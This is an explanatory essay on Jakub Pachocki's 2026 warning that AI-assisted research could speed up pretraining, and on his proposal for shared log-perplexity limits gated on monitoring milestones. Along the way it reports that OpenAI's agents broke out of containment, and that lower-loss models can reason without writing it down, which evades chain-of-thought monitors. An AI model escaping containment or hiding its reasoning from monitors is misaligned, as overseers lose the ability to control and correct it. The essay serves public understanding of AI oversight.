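# Jakub Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could speed up model training as early as 2027

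## What Pachocki said in November 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Jakub Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay on the company's website about pretraining, the first and largest stage in making an AI model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a common measure of pretraining progress, released OpenAI's own scores on it and asked rival developers to agree on limits. AI systems have begun to contribute to the research that improves pretraining, and he warned that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements". He wrote that this could happen "as soon as 2027", as quoted by overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

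This sentence states a possibility, not a forecast, and gives no probability. "Could conceivably" is weak, and "as soon as" marks the early end of a range. Someone who put the chance of such a burst in 2027 at 10% could have written it, as could someone who put it at 50%, and neither would be proved wrong if it didn't happen that year. "Similar" refers to mathematics, where OpenAI's models had begun to answer long-standing open questions one after another.

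Some press coverage made the warning firmer than this. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, quoted "as soon as 2027" in the body, but its headline ended "Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027", which turns the earliest date into the latest. The headline of *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, opened with the claim that humanity has little time left, although its second half kept a "may". Bloomberg's story stayed closer to the original. In the version Deccan Chronicle ran as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the photo caption describes Pachocki as warning that AI "could accelerate advances in its own development as soon as 2027".

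Pachocki, born in Gdańsk in 1991, was a strong competitive programmer in his youth and won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to 虎嗅网. His guarded statements deserve weight mainly because he sees results inside OpenAI that outsiders do not. But OpenAI has a large commercial stake in any rules that follow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately backed the essay and called it the most important thing the company had published in a while (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

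### How developers make a model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run a huge body of text and code through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September 2026, Pachocki (2026) described AI as "grown more than designed". The model's abilities emerge from the repeated adjustments. Nobody writes them in, and researchers find out afterwards what they are.

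This stage produces a base model, which can continue any text a user gives it but does not yet behave like an assistant. Later stages shape that behaviour. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards outputs that score well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Reinforcement learning also produced the "reasoning models", which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

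Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, show how much the later stages matter. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their scores from pretraining were roughly the same, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a single number that combines many tests of a finished model. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Pachocki's answer is that the later methods mostly *harness* an intelligence that pretraining has already put there. On that view, every later stage depends on the base model and would benefit from a burst of progress in pretraining.

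Developers can improve pretraining by using more computing power or by finding better methods. Better methods that yield a stronger model for the same computing power are called algorithmic progress. Examples include a new internal layout for the network, a better rule for making the adjustments, or a better choice of training text. The "fundamental pretraining advancements" in the warning are of this kind. They can improve models sooner than new data centres can, because a data centre takes years to plan and build, while a better method can go into the next training run on existing machines.

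But Pachocki treats the two routes as connected. In *An Alien Mind*, he described new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and wrote that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to accompany access to computing power. Researchers need that computing power because they have to train models to test ideas about training.

### Log-perplexity, the measure in the essay

Pachocki wants developers to track pretraining by how well a base model predicts text it has never seen. Take a passage of N tokens that was not in the training data. For each token in turn, note the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

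log-perplexity = (1/N) × the sum of (−ln p) over all N tokens

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. It is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. Log-perplexity is the average surprisal per token, so lower is better. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss or, in this setting, pretraining loss.

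If the model gives the four correct tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the surprises are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22. They average 0.66, and e to the power 0.66 is about 1.93. Most of the total surprise comes from the token with a probability of 0.2.

Perplexity expresses the average in a form that is easier to picture. If a model gives each of k possible tokens a probability of 1/k, its perplexity is exactly k. A perplexity of 2 therefore means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity figures in the table come from OpenAI, as reported by overfeed.news and Kanchwala. The conversions assume natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning.

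| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Perplexity (equally likely next tokens) | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the model under the first ChatGPT | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.70 | The upper edge of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 2.01 | 50% |

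GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens. For GPT-4, the number was about 2.5. For the model at 0.76 it was slightly more than two, and at 0.70 it is almost exactly two. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 1 divided by the perplexity.

These steps look small given the gap in ability between the first ChatGPT and a model that does original mathematics. This is partly because the measure is an average over every token, including easy ones. OpenAI's test text is computer code, and any competent model can predict a closing bracket or a repeated variable name almost perfectly. Such tokens add almost nothing to the score and leave little room for improvement. The remaining gains presumably come from harder tokens, where a good prediction depends on working out what the program is for.

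Log-perplexity also measures how well a model can compress text. Pachocki calls a pretrained model a "compressor", and notes that this is equivalent to calling it a predictor. In information theory, the better one can predict a text, the fewer bits one needs to store it. An ideal coding scheme built on the model would need about 1.43 million bits for a million tokens at a log-perplexity of 0.99, and about 1.10 million at 0.76. The model can achieve this 23 per cent reduction only by capturing more of the regularities in the text.

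The figures depend on the text used to measure them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI scored 13 base models on one fixed set of code from its own codebase, kept out of training. The same models would get different scores on a different set of documents. Scores also depend on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's total surprise over a passage is 900. If the developer's system cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90; if it cuts the passage into 800 longer ones, the log-perplexity is about 1.13. A score of 0.76 at OpenAI therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 0.76 at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names this as one of the measure's two obvious problems. The other is that the measure covers only pretraining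 and so misses "at least half the picture", which the case of GPT-4o and o3 supports. A chain of thought also doesn't lower a model's perplexity, even when it improves the answers.

### AI in the research, and AI in charge of it

Automated AI research means AI systems doing part or all of the work of inventing, coding and testing ways to build better AI. At one end of the range, a researcher has an idea for a better training method and an AI system writes the code to try it. Further along, the system also proposes ideas, tests them in small experiments, and brings the promising ones to a person, who decides what goes into the next large model. At the far end, AI systems design, train and evaluate their successors without any human decisions, and those successors do the same.

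Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the November debate, the term refers to the fully automated case without human oversight. The warning about 2027 does not depend on that case. *OpenAI首席科学家预警* (秦, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet The Paper, gives Pachocki's view that AI's part in research on pretraining algorithms could significantly change the pace of development even before fully automated, unsupervised self-improvement exists. A laboratory where people still approve every change could move much faster if AI systems bring them a hundred tested ideas in the time that used to yield five.

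The headline on 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家提议限制AI模型开发，警告AI最快2027年自我加速* (2026), from a large Chinese news portal, lost this distinction by saying that AI would achieve "self-evolution" as early as 2027. The article itself made the more modest claim that AI might begin to speed up its own development by then. Pachocki wants to pace progress that still involves people, but developers should stay out of the unsupervised kind altogether while alignment remains uncertain. Kaplan writes that they "must avoid" it, and Pachocki had written in September that the core challenge was to automate AI research in a way that keeps people part of the process.

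### The September essay, and what November added

*An Alien Mind* appeared on 6 September 2026, eleven weeks before the warning. In it, Pachocki dates his concern to a night in mid-2023, when an internal project called RLSlow gave the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale up reasoning models. He recalls staying at the office with a colleague, thinking that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime and wondering how to alert people.

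Three years later, again citing internal results, Pachocki wrote of a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current pace until it led to recursive self-improvement. He used the term more loosely than in November, since he also wrote of finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. He gave no year. He thought the systems of "the next few years" were likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those already seen, and to increasingly drive their own development.

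Pachocki wrote in the essay that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that building an automated AI researcher is one of its main goals. But he stressed that he did not think greatly accelerating deep learning research was the right thing for the research community to do, especially in the short term. He wanted both to strengthen alignment and monitoring as the models improve, with people kept in the loop, and to coordinate a slowdown until there was reason for confidence in those safeguards. Alignment, in his phrase, is getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and monitoring is checking whether it does.

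He closed by saying he believed no lab, his own included, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars, and he asked governments to make international coordination a top priority. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, fairly took this as a call for an industry slowdown. But one version of the story's title left out "for much longer" and had him saying that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, when he had allowed a little more time.

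Pachocki's claims in the two essays differ in strength. In September he expressed a strong expectation about where the present path leads but gave no date. In November he named a date for something narrower, a burst of advances in pretraining, which he called conceivable. He did not predict recursive self-improvement in 2027 in either essay, though a reader could wrongly infer that by combining the confidence of the first with the date in the second.

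Besides the year, the November essay added evidence that outsiders could examine. *An Alien Mind* had cited internal results without showing any. This time OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores from GPT-3.5 onwards, including a marked acceleration in 2026. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve.

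Pachocki also made the September hope for shared safety bars more specific. He proposed what amounts to a development limit, a measured level of capability that developers agree not to pass until they have met a stated safety milestone. The limit would be based on "perplexity and other measurements", a phrase quoted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Stanciuc noted that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect.

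## Pachocki's argument for setting limits before the speed-up arrives

Pachocki reaches his call for limits in five steps:

1. Lower log-perplexity has brought new abilities that nobody predicted.
2. OpenAI had put open mathematical problems to its models for over a year, and solutions came one after another once a model reached about 0.76.
3. Deep learning also holds simple insights that went unfound for years, so a similar burst is possible there.
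4. AI will help with alignment and monitoring too, but perhaps not fast enough.
5. Developers should therefore agree on limits beforehand.

The year 2027 applies only to the burst in deep learning research. The rest of the argument either describes what has already happened or would hold whenever a burst came.

### Lower loss and the open problems

On OpenAI's internal test, fluent conversation appeared with GPT-3.5, while expert-level cybersecurity and original mathematics appeared only once the loss fell below 0.8. Researchers can forecast the loss fairly well for a given training method, because it falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, but they can't reliably predict from it which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, said of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth"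 had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

But falling loss has not been the only source of surprises. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Someone who tracked only the loss would have seen almost no change between 2023 and late 2025. The first step of Pachocki's argument still holds, since it requires only that drops in loss tend to bring surprises, but this history counts against using loss as the only measure.

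Pachocki's mathematical evidence comes from inside OpenAI, which for more than a year gave its models problems that no mathematician had solved. According to 虎嗅网's account of the essay, when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in a Slack thread. Staff who had once done mathematics themselves found it almost surreal.

This is better evidence than a rising benchmark score, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers. But it covers only one transition at one company, and the models also differed in their later training, so 0.76 may reflect both better pretraining and better reinforcement learning.

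A gradual fall in loss can produce a sudden run of results. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. The chance of a complete proof is then p^100, which is 0.6% at p = 0.95 and 13% at p = 0.98. If the model tries 20 times and keeps any proof that is correct, the chance of at least one success is 11% at p = 0.95 and 94% at p = 0.98. Real proofs are less tidy, since a model can notice a mistake and go back, but a small improvement in reliability still takes long problems from almost hopeless to routine.

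The 20 tries help only if someone can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, which is possible with mathematical proofs but much harder in research on training.

### From mathematics to deep learning

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years, shows how little effort it now takes to check a proof. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof made with the company's model Claude. It came with about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. 虎嗅网 reports that a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that both the statement and the proof were correct. Other people repeated the check with different tools and got the same result.

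Ideas about training can't be checked this way. If an AI system proposes a new rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers, deduction can't establish that the rule will lower the next large model's loss. Researchers have to train one model with the rule and another without it, then compare them. They start with small models to save money, but repeat the comparison at increasing sizes because a gain on a small model sometimes shrinks or vanishes on a large one. The 20 tries in the arithmetic above therefore become 20 series of experiments, each using computing power that is also needed to test other ideas.

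Pachocki acknowledges this difference but replies that deep learning, too, has simple insights that went unfound for years. If researchers had the means to test such an insight, the obstacle was thinking of it, and models have begun to produce ideas in mathematics.

Residual connections fit his reply well. By 2015, researchers had found that adding layers to an image-recognition network eventually made it worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft solved this by adding each block's input back to its output, so a block that had computed F(x) now computed F(x) + x. A block with nothing useful to add could learn to output zero and pass its input along unchanged, so extra layers no longer did harm. The team trained a network of 152 layers, about eight times as deep as a leading design from the year before. Large language models still use residual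 connections. They take one line of code and only mathematics that researchers already had in the 1980s, although some earlier networks had used similar connections. Testing them also took little compute, because the benefit appears in small networks trained on 60,000 thumbnail images.

How to divide computing power between model size and training text is a more awkward case. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it to train larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the amount of text should grow in step with the model. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Training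 each took roughly the same computing power. Although the new rule is simple, Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models to establish it. An AI system that had guessed the rule in 2020 would still have needed many of those runs to convince anyone.

Examples like these show that researchers have overlooked simple ideas before, but not how many remain. Far more people work on deep learning now than in 2015, and they may have already found the easy ones. Yet large numbers of mathematicians had searched their field for centuries, and the models still found things they had missed. It would be surprising if a much younger field had nothing comparable left. It is harder to tell whether a model can recognise a promising training idea without running the experiment, and skill at proofs is weak evidence that it can.

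Pachocki's assessment of AI as a researcher was more modest in the spring. In a March interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he said AI could finish a week's worth of his coding for experiments over a weekend, but he did not yet trust it with complex design work. The burst he describes in November would require good ideas, or good suggestions about a person's half-formed ones, as well as faster coding.

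Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, disagrees with the optimists about speed on this point. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large training systems within a few years, which would make experiments far easier. He does not expect this to make the models themselves "dramatically different in nature". As engineering stops being the obstacle, good ideas become more valuable, and he thinks people will still have to find them. Lambert wrote in October, before the Riemann proof, which weakens the claim that models can't contribute deep ideas in general but doesn't settle whether they can do so where ideas have to be tested by experiment.

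Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew the same analogy nine days before Pachocki and took it much further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He extrapolates from AI's progress in fields with checkable answers to AI research itself, and expects systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. Pachocki's third step doesn't require systems that good, because a handful of simple insights could produce a burst in pretraining even if the systems that found them were mediocre researchers in most other respects.

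Pretraining is also the part of deep learning that most resembles mathematics, because researchers can test a new method by measuring whether it lowers the loss on unseen text. An AI system can try many small variations overnight and rank them without human judgment. That makes a burst of progress more plausible in pretraining than in, say, the design of a model's character. Forecasters disagree on how to model research bottlenecks, and so on how far scarce computing power would hold back such a burst. The third step holds as a statement of what could happen, but the analogy with mathematics alone gives little reason to prefer 2027 to 2029.

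His worry about safety research is based on the same contrast. Pachocki expects AI systems to help with alignment as well as pretraining. But a pretraining researcher has a score that shows whether an idea worked, while an alignment researcher usually has to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere. If AI speeds up research most where results are easy to score, pretraining will advance faster than alignment. Evidence on alignment and monitoring is needed to tell whether this is happening.

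### Two separate reasons for haste

Pachocki worries about a possible burst of speed in 2027, and also about what models might be able to do however quickly they improve. According to overfeed.news, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody knows what these would be, and 虎嗅网 adds that today's tests may not cover them at all.

The range is fairly close. Its upper edge is 0.06 below the model that began to solve open problems, a slightly smaller drop than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

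This expectation is in some tension with the first step of his argument. If nobody could predict which abilities would come at which loss, it is hard to see how anyone can know that 0.68 to 0.70 matters more than 0.72. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear there. He extends a pattern in which sizeable drops in loss have brought something new, which supports expecting a surprise somewhere below 0.76 but gives less support to such exact boundaries. They may just be the losses he expects the next models to reach.

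Neither worry depends on the other. Developers could reach 0.70 without a burst, by building larger data centres and making the usual small improvements. A burst could also take them through the range in 2027 without revealing anything alarming. The timing becomes hard if both happen together. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss falls by 0.04 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would then take eighteen months, during which safety researchers could study each new model before the next one arrived. At three times that pace, they would have six months.

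If no burst comes in 2027, most of the proposal still stands:

| Part of the proposal | What it rests on | Without a burst in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their loss scores | Loss as a gauge of how strong a base model is | Unaffected |
| They agree on a level not to pass | Unknown abilities at lower loss | Still needed, but models reach the level later |
| They meet a safety milestone before passing it | Present monitoring is not good enough for stronger models | Unaffected, with more time to meet it |
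| They agree now | A burst could outrun the negotiations | Much weaker |

Even then, the argument for agreeing early partly holds. Before a breakthrough, no developer knows which of them will make it, so each has reason to accept a limit that binds everyone. Afterwards, the leader has an advantage to protect. A limit set well below today's loss would also do developers little harm if progress turned out to be slow, because none of them would reach it for years. A limit set at today's loss would restrict them immediately, whether or not research sped up. The harm from being wrong about 2027 therefore depends on the level of the limit, which Pachocki leaves open.

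### The limit as he proposes it

Developers would stay within a first limit, set by log-perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached what Pachocki calls "a certain concrete milestone", in the passage that Larsen and colleagues quote. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Developers could then move to the next limit, which would have its own milestone. When he announced the essay on X, Pachocki wrote of progress "gated on our ability to understand AI behavior".

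He has a good reason to want a successor to those monitors. They read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so they depend on the model reasoning in writing. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI researchers reported on 10 November that models with lower pretraining loss can manage more complex reasoning without writing it down. Each drop in loss may therefore weaken the main tool for watching the resulting model, which is why a limit tied to loss fits well with a milestone tied to monitoring.

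Log-perplexity is also a practical tripwire because a developer can compute it at any point in a pretraining run, by scoring the partly trained model on text kept out of training. The developer can see a limit approaching and stop before the model goes through reinforcement learning or reaches users. Most tests of what a model can do have to wait until it is finished.

Besides the limit, Pachocki wants developers to agree on common ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims, Stanciuc reports. He doesn't name anyone outside the industry to check them. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) finds no outside checks in his essay or in the one that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November.

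Pachocki also gives no level or start date for the limit. If the unknown abilities are the reason for a limit, the first one would naturally be somewhat above 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but he does not say so. To analyse the idea, Larsen and colleagues had to supply their own simple version, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Pachocki's wording is compatible with both a freeze at today's level and a limit just above 0.70, which are very different policies. His milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, is also underspecified. It is "concrete" only once developers have agreed on what the successor must detect, how often, and in which models. Otherwise, a company eager to proceed could declare its newest monitor good enough.

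### Four weaknesses he concedes

Pachocki names four problems with log-perplexity as a basis for limits, which Larsen and colleagues list before adding their own criticisms.

One problem is that scores are difficult to compare between developers. Part of the difficulty comes from cutting text into tokens, and developers could easily remove it by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead. A passage of 3,600 characters with a total surprise of 900 would then score 0.25 per character, however the system cuts it. The scores would still depend on the choice of text, since OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code. A shared public text would soon end up in training data and become useless, so the developers would need a secret one, held by someone they all trusted and allowed to run their unreleased base models on it.

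Log-perplexity also gives developers little to act on. If a test shows that a model can break into a bank's network, the developer knows which safeguard to add and whom to warn, but nobody can learn that from a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.74. Loss has this drawback because it isn't tied to particular dangers. That is also why it appeals to Pachocki, since a measure tied to particular dangers would miss the ones no one has thought of.

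He also concedes that the measure doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. One example is the gap between GPT-4o and o3, most of which had already appeared with o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models. In figures from Kaplan that The Rupture Brief cites, o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index with the same loss as GPT-4o, about 0.904. A perplexity limit below 0.904 would have allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3. This is the most serious of the four weaknesses, because a company that has stopped at a pretraining limit still has strong reasons to improve its models by other means. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for a remedy, but he doesn't specify one.

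The last problem is the unknown floor. Some of any text is unpredictable in principle, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a variable. No model can push its loss below the level set by that randomness, and nobody knows where the level is. The effect on a limit can be large. Researchers often describe loss with a formula such as:

loss = floor + k × C^(−a)

Here C is the computing power spent on training, and k and a are constants. The 2022 results from Hoffmann's team imply that a is about 0.15. With that value, going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's chart takes about 23 times as much computing power if the floor is 0.60, but about 2.5 times as much if the floor is 0.30. Nobody can tell how much capability lies between 0.70 and the floor either, which makes it hard to decide how many limits developers will need or how far apart to put them.

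Pachocki still prefers log-perplexity to ordinary benchmarks, which he considers open to interpretation and easy to game. But his concessions show that he regards it as one part of a limit, and even by his own account, a rule based on log-perplexity alone would be hard to defend.

### The "stopping point", and why no company can stop alone

Pachocki put the case more bluntly in a rare interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December. "We must establish a stopping point" for the capabilities of future models, he said, calling this "a hard coordination problem" for the industry and, more importantly, internationally. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Floats an AI Stopping Point*, took him to be thinking of stopping entirely. That reading is understandable but probably too strong, because the essay lets developers pass each limit once they have met its milestone. Pachocki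 also told the magazine that the right approach is "to not train things that we cannot control", which would mean a permanent stop only if developers never learned to control such models.

The interview goes beyond the essay in two respects. Pachocki rejected relying on better alignment alone, and said that the extensive monitoring OpenAI had set up after its agents broke out of containment earlier in the year would not be enough. He also put more emphasis on how soon the speed-up could come. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*, Faisal (2026) quotes him urging the field to take seriously the possibility of breakthroughs "over the next months", especially in pretraining. In November he had written "as soon as 2027". With the new year three weeks away, the two phrases can refer to the same dates, but the later one emphasizes the early end of the range.

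Pachocki's greatest fear is an arms race that produces systems smarter than people and beyond their control. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) reports his view that one company can't prevent this by itself. He said developers want to slow down, but any company that does so alone risks handing control of the technology's future to those that don't.

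Whether a voluntary agreement could work depends on how far Pachocki is right about what developers want. Suppose two companies each score both slowing down as 3, racing while the other slows as 2, both racing as 1, and slowing alone as 0. Each company then prefers to slow down if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The companies mainly need confidence in each other, which published loss curves would help to provide. But if racing while the other slows scores 4 instead of 2, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and a promise to slow down means little without inspection and penalties. Pachocki's description of the industry fits the first case. His company's rivals, their investors and the Chinese laboratories may not all see it that way, and one developer determined to race would be enough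 to undermine the agreement for the rest.

OpenAI has shown that a company can slow down alone for a short time. Altman and Brockman wrote that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Pachocki is concerned with longer halts, during which a rival could take the lead and keep it. Faisal reports that MIT Technology Review also urged some scepticism, since a warning that a technology is dangerously powerful can also serve as marketing for the company that sells it. No developer had agreed to a limit when the interview appeared. Gizmodo asked OpenAI whether it had a formal policy on the stopping point its chief scientist had called for, but had received no reply when Dellinger's article was published.

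## Why forecasters disagree about how far AI can speed up AI research

Pachocki attached no probability to a burst in 2027. Other people's published forecasts of AI progress give dates from 2027 to 2030. The dates differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Their real disagreement is mostly about whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster or slower, and how much research work will take as long as it does today, however capable the models become.

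### When research gains compound

People who expect the largest speed-up base their case on a feedback loop in which better training methods produce a stronger model with the same computing power, and the stronger model does more of the research that finds better methods. Economists measure these methods by their efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months.

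AI adds research effort, but each further doubling of efficiency also takes more effort than the last. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and they can make each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data.

The number r expresses the balance. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. In the simplest version of the model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research effort grows in step with efficiency. To double efficiency once more, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the AI researchers now work twice as fast as they did one doubling ago. So:

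time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much research at twice the speed, which makes it about 11% quicker than the last. With r = 0.8 it takes 2.38 times as much research and is about 19% slower. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First two doublings (4-fold gain) | First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold gain) |
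|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% slower | 13 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% quicker | 11 months | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 29% quicker | 10 months | 1.7 years |

Over ten doublings r makes an enormous difference. Over the first two it hardly matters.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has developed the compounding argument in the most detail. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote its main report on the subject in 2025, call a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion. It would not require new factories or power stations, so it could proceed as fast as researchers can train and test models. Forethought does not expect the acceleration to continue forever. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into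 one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

Patel adds that AI research may suit AI because developers mostly just want to know whether a recipe trains a better model. Mathematicians want theories as well as answers, and models have so far been better at answers. Working through thousands of candidate recipes would therefore be far more useful to AI developers than working through random conjectures is to mathematicians. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier because its main ingredient, attention, was already in use.

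### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency over a past period by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli, of the research centre GovAI, estimates that efficiency grew by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. This estimate is based mainly on how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen, pooled with three estimates based on training. Research effort, measured by staff at the leading developers, grew by about 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives r = 1.07.

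Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and two colleagues based theirs on the history of chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, used language models and image recognition, and Davidson and Houlden also used image recognition.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
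| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which supports compounding. But all except one of the ranges extend to 1 or below, and the inputs are poor. Published estimates of yearly efficiency growth in language models range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for the whole training process. Dividing those by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives values from 0.5 to 2.7.

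A deeper problem with counting only staff is that it may credit extra researchers with some progress that came from extra chips, because developers' computing power was growing very fast in the same years. Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and computing power and, using rough figures, get r = 1.

Even a value above 1 isn't enough if AI can do only some of the research. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do must grow fast enough to keep the remaining human tasks from limiting overall progress. The evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to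 people, and the central estimate comfortably meets the second condition.

The result for efficiency could go either way. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges and got an explosion in 49% of them, though he explicitly declines to treat that figure as a probability. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The result therefore depends mostly on the rate of efficiency growth, which developers could measure but outsiders can only guess at. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is what many sceptics worry about.

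Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and by spring 2026 the company's engineers were reporting a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That works out to about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the 15% needed. The engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true gain per point is likely even smaller.

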